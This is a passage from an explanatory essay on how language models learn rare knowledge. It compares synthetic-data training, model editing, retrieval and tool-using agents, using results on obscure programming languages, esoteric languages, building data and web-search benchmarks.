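|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 6% |
| The documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 27% |
| No training, right document in the prompt | 66% | 44% |
| Larger model (70B), right document in the prompt | 91% | 57% |

On the Wikipedia questions, training with Active Reading worked almost as well as giving the model the document. It did much worse on the financial questions, many of which require reasoning as well as a fact. On these questions too, the larger model with the document did much better than the trained one.

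Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many articles to the training set, even though the set still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. They restored accuracy by raising the learning rate (making larger changes to the parameters at each step) and mixing in more ordinary pre-training text. They then generated a trillion tokens of text from 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on that text. The model outperformed the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

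In 2026, training overtook a standard retrieval system in some tests. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that earlier training methods levelled off 4.6% behind retrieval on the collection that Yang and colleagues had used. Mixing generated documents and generated questions in equal parts raised the model's score to 67.0%, which was 2.6% higher than retrieval in relative terms but less than two percentage points higher. An improved version beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and question set. Trained models that also used retrieval did 9.1% better than retrieval alone.

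Han and colleagues suspected that documents mainly teach facts, while questions also teach a model how to recall them. To test this, they mixed documents about the stories with questions about unrelated medical records. The mix worked better than the story documents alone, but not as well as questions about the stories. The result fits the distinction Calderon and colleagues draw between encoding a fact and recalling it.

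These methods need a lot of generated text. To match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model needed generated text about 102 times the size of the original corpus, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed about 813 times. *SPA* (2026) reports that five rewritten versions of each passage were too few for a model to learn the contents well, and that 27 worked better. Newer methods may need less. In *DKL* (2026), generating eight times as many questions improved the paper's method by only 2.24%, while a competing method gained more than 10%.

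Retrieval can help a model even when it returns text the model was trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and let them retrieve from either new web text or their own training text. Retrieval from the training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieval from new text. Much of the benefit for these small models therefore came from making old material easier to use, not from supplying new information.

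### Editing one fact at a time

A third way to change the parameters is *model editing*, which aims to insert a single fact without affecting anything else. ROME, one of the best-known methods, finds the layer where a fact appears to be stored and alters that layer so that the model gives the new answer.

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, tested five editing methods on facts from a clinical database, such as which treatment a disease requires. They counted a fact as rare if fewer than ten PubMed papers mentioned both its subject and its answer. By this definition, 81% of the test facts were rare.

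Before it was edited with ROME, BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 23% less accurate on rare facts than on popular ones, in relative terms. Editing raised its accuracy on rare facts by about 52%, but this was still 16% lower than its accuracy on popular ones. Edited models repeated a new fact in its original form 98% of the time, with almost no difference between rare and popular facts. They answered reworded questions correctly 68% of the time for rare facts and 73% for popular ones.

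ROME also changed about one in six of the model's answers to unrelated questions. Another method, MEMIT, changed only about 2% of those answers for rare facts, but the model then answered fewer than half of the reworded questions correctly.

Yi and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to questions with several right answers, which are common among rare facts. Hypertension, for instance, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the target, so they may have marked some true answers wrong.

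### Cost, updating and access

Suppose the sports centre's Tidemark manuals come to a million tokens, split into 100-token chunks. If Han and colleagues' figure for a 14-billion-parameter model also held for manuals, training would require generating about 102 million tokens. Retrieval adds five chunks, or 500 tokens, to each question, so the retrieved text would reach that total after about 204,000 questions. The break-even point is probably later, because generated tokens usually cost more than prompt tokens and the training itself costs money. A company that answers millions of questions a month might still find training cheaper.

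Retrieval has a stronger advantage when information changes. If Tidemark's next version measures `gap` in minutes, someone only has to replace one page in the index. A model trained on a hundred restatements of the old unit would need new training to override them, and the changed functions in Ashik and colleagues' tests show how persistent old versions can be. Badhe and colleagues consider retrieval particularly effective for rare knowledge that appears after a model's training ends.

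Some newer methods imitate a retriever inside the model to make this easier. *RING* (2026) compares several, including one called LAG, which trains a separate small set of added parameters for each document and chooses among the sets when a question arrives. A developer could presumably replace one document's set without changing the others.

Retrieval also works with any model that accepts a prompt. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, and *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested how well such services add new knowledge. But customers don't get the parameters, so they can't use ROME or the weight-difference method. Giagnorio and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3-mini only examples and documentation, on the grounds that nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune a closed model, which overstates the restriction. Open models can also lack a version needed for training. Giagnorio and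 colleagues had to use the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 for continued pre-training because no base version of the 32-billion-parameter model was available.

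## Agents that search, run code and test

Ordinary retrieval gives a model one set of passages and one chance to answer. If the right page isn't in the set, or the model misreads it, nothing reveals the mistake. An agent can search again in different words, run its program and read the error message.

Suppose each search of the Tidemark manual has a 70% chance of finding the right page. If searches failed independently, at least one of three would find it 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The real figure is lower, because a page that one query misses is often hard to find with the next. The agent also has to notice when a search has failed, and running the program is often the easiest way to check.

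### Running the code in Cangjie and Idris

Shen and colleagues also measured what documentation, repeated searching and running code each add on their 155 Cangjie problems. In the simplest setup, the model writes one search query and gets the five closest chunks of the official documentation. In the second, it can search up to five times. In the third, it works as an agent for up to 15 turns and can search, browse the table of contents, look up a type, run any piece of code, and try its program on public tests. Separate, private tests determine whether the problem counts as solved.

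| Problems solved | No documentation | One search | Up to five searches | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 40% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 46% | 53% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 59% | 66% | 82% |

When Shen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-Max's agent from running and testing code, it solved 83 problems, one more than with five searches. It also solved 83 when it could run code but not search the documentation by meaning, so it needed both abilities to do better. Only the agents saw the results of the public tests, so part of their lead must come from that extra information.

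The results also allow a comparison of retrieval with further training. A 7-billion-parameter model specially trained to translate Java into Cangjie got 61% of translation problems right. The three larger models scored lower with repeated searches (41% to 58%) and higher as agents (64% to 76%).

Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, found the same order with GPT-5 and Idris. Idris is a functional language with about 2,300 GitHub repositories and a very strict compiler. GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 exercises unaided and 34 with passages from the reference manual. It solved 54 when a program returned compiler errors and failed tests to it for up to 20 rounds. (The gains in the paper's table imply 23 unaided, so one of its counts is off by one.)

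Having twenty attempts doesn't by itself explain GPT-5's jump to 54 solved exercises. With error messages from the exercise website, it solved 27 after one round and still 27 after five. On the hardest exercises, most rounds were spent fixing compiler errors, and once a program compiled, it usually needed few more rounds to pass the tests. Syntax was also the main obstacle for models writing Gleam and MoonBit.

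### Six agents and four esoteric languages

The largest gains are in the esoteric languages. In Sharma and Chopra's tests, models given documentation in the prompt solved at most 11.2% of the 80 problems in any language, even with feedback from the interpreter. Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems in four of the languages to six agents. Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session, with its own files, unlimited runs of a local interpreter and three graded submissions per problem. This table shows how many problems each agent solved.

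| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh reasoning) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |

Two repeat sessions changed each of these counts by at most two problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to popular Python projects, the same six agents score within seven points of one another. Scores on familiar code are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do in an unfamiliar language.

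The agents had no better documentation than the earlier models. Each prompt contained a short reference card with the language's commands, some standard patterns and common mistakes. An appendix lists a ban on web search among the usual rules, but the Brainfuck prompt reproduced in the paper doesn't include it.

The two set-ups differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't show how much each one matters. The earlier models had at most five rounds of feedback on each problem, while the agents could take many turns, each with the same token limit as one of the earlier models' responses. The agents could also write programs in other languages and reuse code from one problem in the next. But they had less help with testing, because the earlier models saw the expected output when a test failed, while the agents had to invent their own test inputs and the grader never showed them the hidden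 ones. Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were tested in both studies. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 went from zero to 80 and Kimi K2.5 from zero to 25, though Kimi gained only a few problems in each of the other languages. Whitespace scores probably rose so much because an agent can have a script write the file instead of typing invisible characters in a reply.

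### A Python program that writes the Brainfuck

The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs that print Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing the code directly. Sharma and colleagues call this *metaprogramming*. Nothing in the prompt suggested this approach.

Generating Brainfuck with Python helps because Brainfuck has no variable names. A program reaches its memory cells by moving left and right, so every instruction depends on where the last one stopped. To add the value in cell 3 to cell 7, starting from cell 0, the code is `>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`. It moves to cell 3, then repeats a loop that subtracts one, goes four cells right, adds one and comes back, until cell 3 is empty. If the programmer later decides to keep the first value in cell 5, the arrows around every use of it have to change. A Python function can keep track of the current position and work out how many arrows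 are needed.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 characters. Its handwritten program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, was 1,884 characters long and failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python library that tracks the current cell, assigns cells to named values and stores each number as decimal digits, one per cell, with another cell for the sign. The digits need separate cells because a single cell can't hold a number above 255, so 250 + 10 would come out as 4. The library produced a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. Opus used the library for the next problem, multiplication, and for the rest of the session.

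To test whether this strategy was responsible, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the languages directly and removed the tools that could run a generator. On Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The agents kept most of the gain when they could write generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, with Opus solving 55 to 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solving 77 to 79. They therefore needed a language they knew well, but it didn't have to be Python.

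The ban also removed the agents' access to the command line, which they could have used for other things, such as scripts that test many inputs. So the drop may overstate the effect of the generators. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with 5 at best in the earlier tests. Being able to run and revise a program many times seems to have helped on its own.

Nobody outside the companies can rule out that the training data included similar generators. Sharma and colleagues estimate that public Brainfuck files are about 100,000 times rarer than Python files, but some do exist.

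### Written advice against working code

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether weaker agents lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. One group got detailed written advice based on Opus's session, which told them to write a Python generator, build specific functions, store numbers as digits and test particular cases. Another group got the advice plus a small library of helper code, but no solved problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

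| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

With the library, Sonnet matched Opus on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. So Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use a generator once they had its difficult parts, but couldn't reliably build those parts from a description. Haiku couldn't use the parts even when it had them. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of local interpreter runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages, but Haiku stayed near the bottom.

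The Brainfuck version of the library also included Opus's notes on common mistakes. The Befunge-98 version contained one file, a simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, although the agents already had an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini's score still rose from 15 to 64 without any generator code. Perhaps a Python simulator was easier to call from the agents' own test scripts, or easier to adapt so that it showed what went wrong.

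This suggests a different kind of reference material for rare technical tasks. Documentation for a language usually describes each command, and advice describes how to combine them. Where commands are easy to combine wrongly, it may help more to supply functions that someone has already tested, or a tool for trying out code. For Tidemark, that could mean shipping the manual with a function that converts a pause from minutes to seconds. The sports centre's agent could then merge bookings correctly without reading the line about units.

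### Facts that no manual contains

A study of building data shows that helper code can also do harm. Architects and engineers exchange digital models of buildings that list every wall, door and pipe, but the files store the same information differently. The width of a door may appear as "Width", "NominalWidth" or "Breite", and one building's second floor is named "OK OG2". A language model can't learn which name a particular file uses from the manual for the software library that opens these files.

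Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, tested two ways of answering questions about such files. In the first, a model writes one program, sees its output once and answers. In the second, an agent writes and runs programs repeatedly, examining how the file is organised as it goes. They tested two Zhipu AI models on 514 questions. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, with and without documentation or handwritten helper functions.

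| | No help | Documentation | Helper functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7, one program | 19.1% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| GLM 4.7, exploring | 56.0% | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| GLM 4.5 Air (smaller), exploring | 25.7% | 30.6% | 15.4% |

Exploration raised the larger model's score by 37 points, while documentation raised it by 0.6 points, which is well within chance. The smaller model gained 4.9 points from documentation. It also did better when exploring without help than the larger model did with one program.

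Exploring helped most on questions that required calculation, where GLM 4.7 scored 67%, compared with 5% when limited to one program. In one case, the agent had to find the volume of concrete in a building's walls, which the file doesn't state. Over 13 rounds, despite several failed calls, it found which layers of the walls were concrete, computed the walls' volumes and worked out how much of that volume was concrete. With only one program, the model declined to answer.

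Hellin and colleagues point out that the library is mature and probably well represented in training text, so GLM 4.7 may already have known what the documentation contained. The result therefore doesn't show that documentation is useless to a strong agent. With Tidemark, an agent would have to read the manual or experiment before it could write a useful call.

The smaller model scored 10 points lower with the helper functions. It kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of rounds, and it left half of the questions unanswered. Sonnet's apparently opposite experience with Brainfuck involved a different kind of helper. Brainfuck's rules are the same in every problem, so a correct function stays correct. A function that looks up a door's width has to assume where the file stores it, and many files store it somewhere else.

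### Searching the web for obscure facts

Single searches often miss pages about rare names, but agents now overcome much of this weakness for facts on public web pages. The 1,266 questions in the BrowseComp test have answers that are obscure but well supported by evidence scattered across the web (LLM Stats, *BrowseComp Long Context 256k*). In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' reports, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 90.8% on agentic search for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model.

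A model's skill in searching matters as well as its size. *Bathys* (2026) describes an open model with only 9 billion parameters that scored 66.5% on BrowseComp after training as a search agent, 48 points more than the model it started from. Its score also rose from 29% to 61% on Seal-0, a set of 111 questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results.

Agents' scores on public benchmarks may be too high when they search the live web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) discusses how an agent's own searches can inflate its results, for example if it finds a page that gives away the answers. BrowseComp-Plus has agents search a fixed collection of 100,000 documents instead. According to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), people verified the supporting documents, and the collection also contains misleading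 ones. In *CORE* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of research answered 80.1% of the benchmark's 830 questions correctly.

These tests cover pages that a single search would miss, but not pages that don't exist or can't be trusted. Every BrowseComp-Plus question has its supporting documents in the collection. An agent could probably find the line about Tidemark's `gap` setting if the manual were online, but more searching wouldn't reveal a typo in that line.

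### When checking is expensive

Running the function would reveal the error, and such feedback is the main reason agents do so well at programming. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a compiler can report the kind of error and its line, and a test can show the expected and actual results. Lean gave Claude a similar check on every step of the Riemann proof. Few other fields have checks as quick or exact.

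The quality of the check limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose each of an agent's attempts at a task has an independent 30% chance of being right, and the check always accepts a right answer.

- If the check rejects every wrong answer, the agent succeeds within ten attempts 97% of the time.
- If it accepts one wrong answer in five, only 68% of the answers it accepts are right (0.3 out of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), however many attempts the agent makes.
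- If it accepts everything, the agent is right 30% of the time, as if it had never checked.

Programs in rare technical fields often fall between these cases. `gap=15` runs without an error, so a check that only looks for crashes accepts it. The sports centre can catch the mistake because it knows which bookings ought to be joined. Similarly, the agents working in esoteric languages could write their own tests for an addition program because they already knew what the sum of two numbers should be. But someone who uses an obscure package to compute an unfamiliar physical quantity may not know what the right output looks like. Sometimes a partial check is possible, such as a simple case with a known solution or a second method that should give the same result.

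In other fields, testing an answer is slow or harmful. A lawyer may learn that a filing broke a lower court's procedural rule only when the court rejects it. Doctors can't keep trying treatments on a patient with a rare disease until one works. The only real test of a sentence in Kalamang is to ask one of the language's few speakers. Repeated searching still helps in these fields, but only as far as the written sources are complete and correct.

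Hellin and colleagues consider their best accuracy, 55% to 57%, too low for unsupervised use where safety depends on the answer. An engineer who had to recheck every figure would save little time, unless the agent also showed where in the file each figure came from.

Some of these checks could take less work if an expert tested a helper function once for agents to reuse, or wrote a simulator for a machine that is too expensive to experiment on. Both methods require someone who knows the field well, and they work best when its rules stay the same from one case to the next, as in Brainfuck but not in building files.
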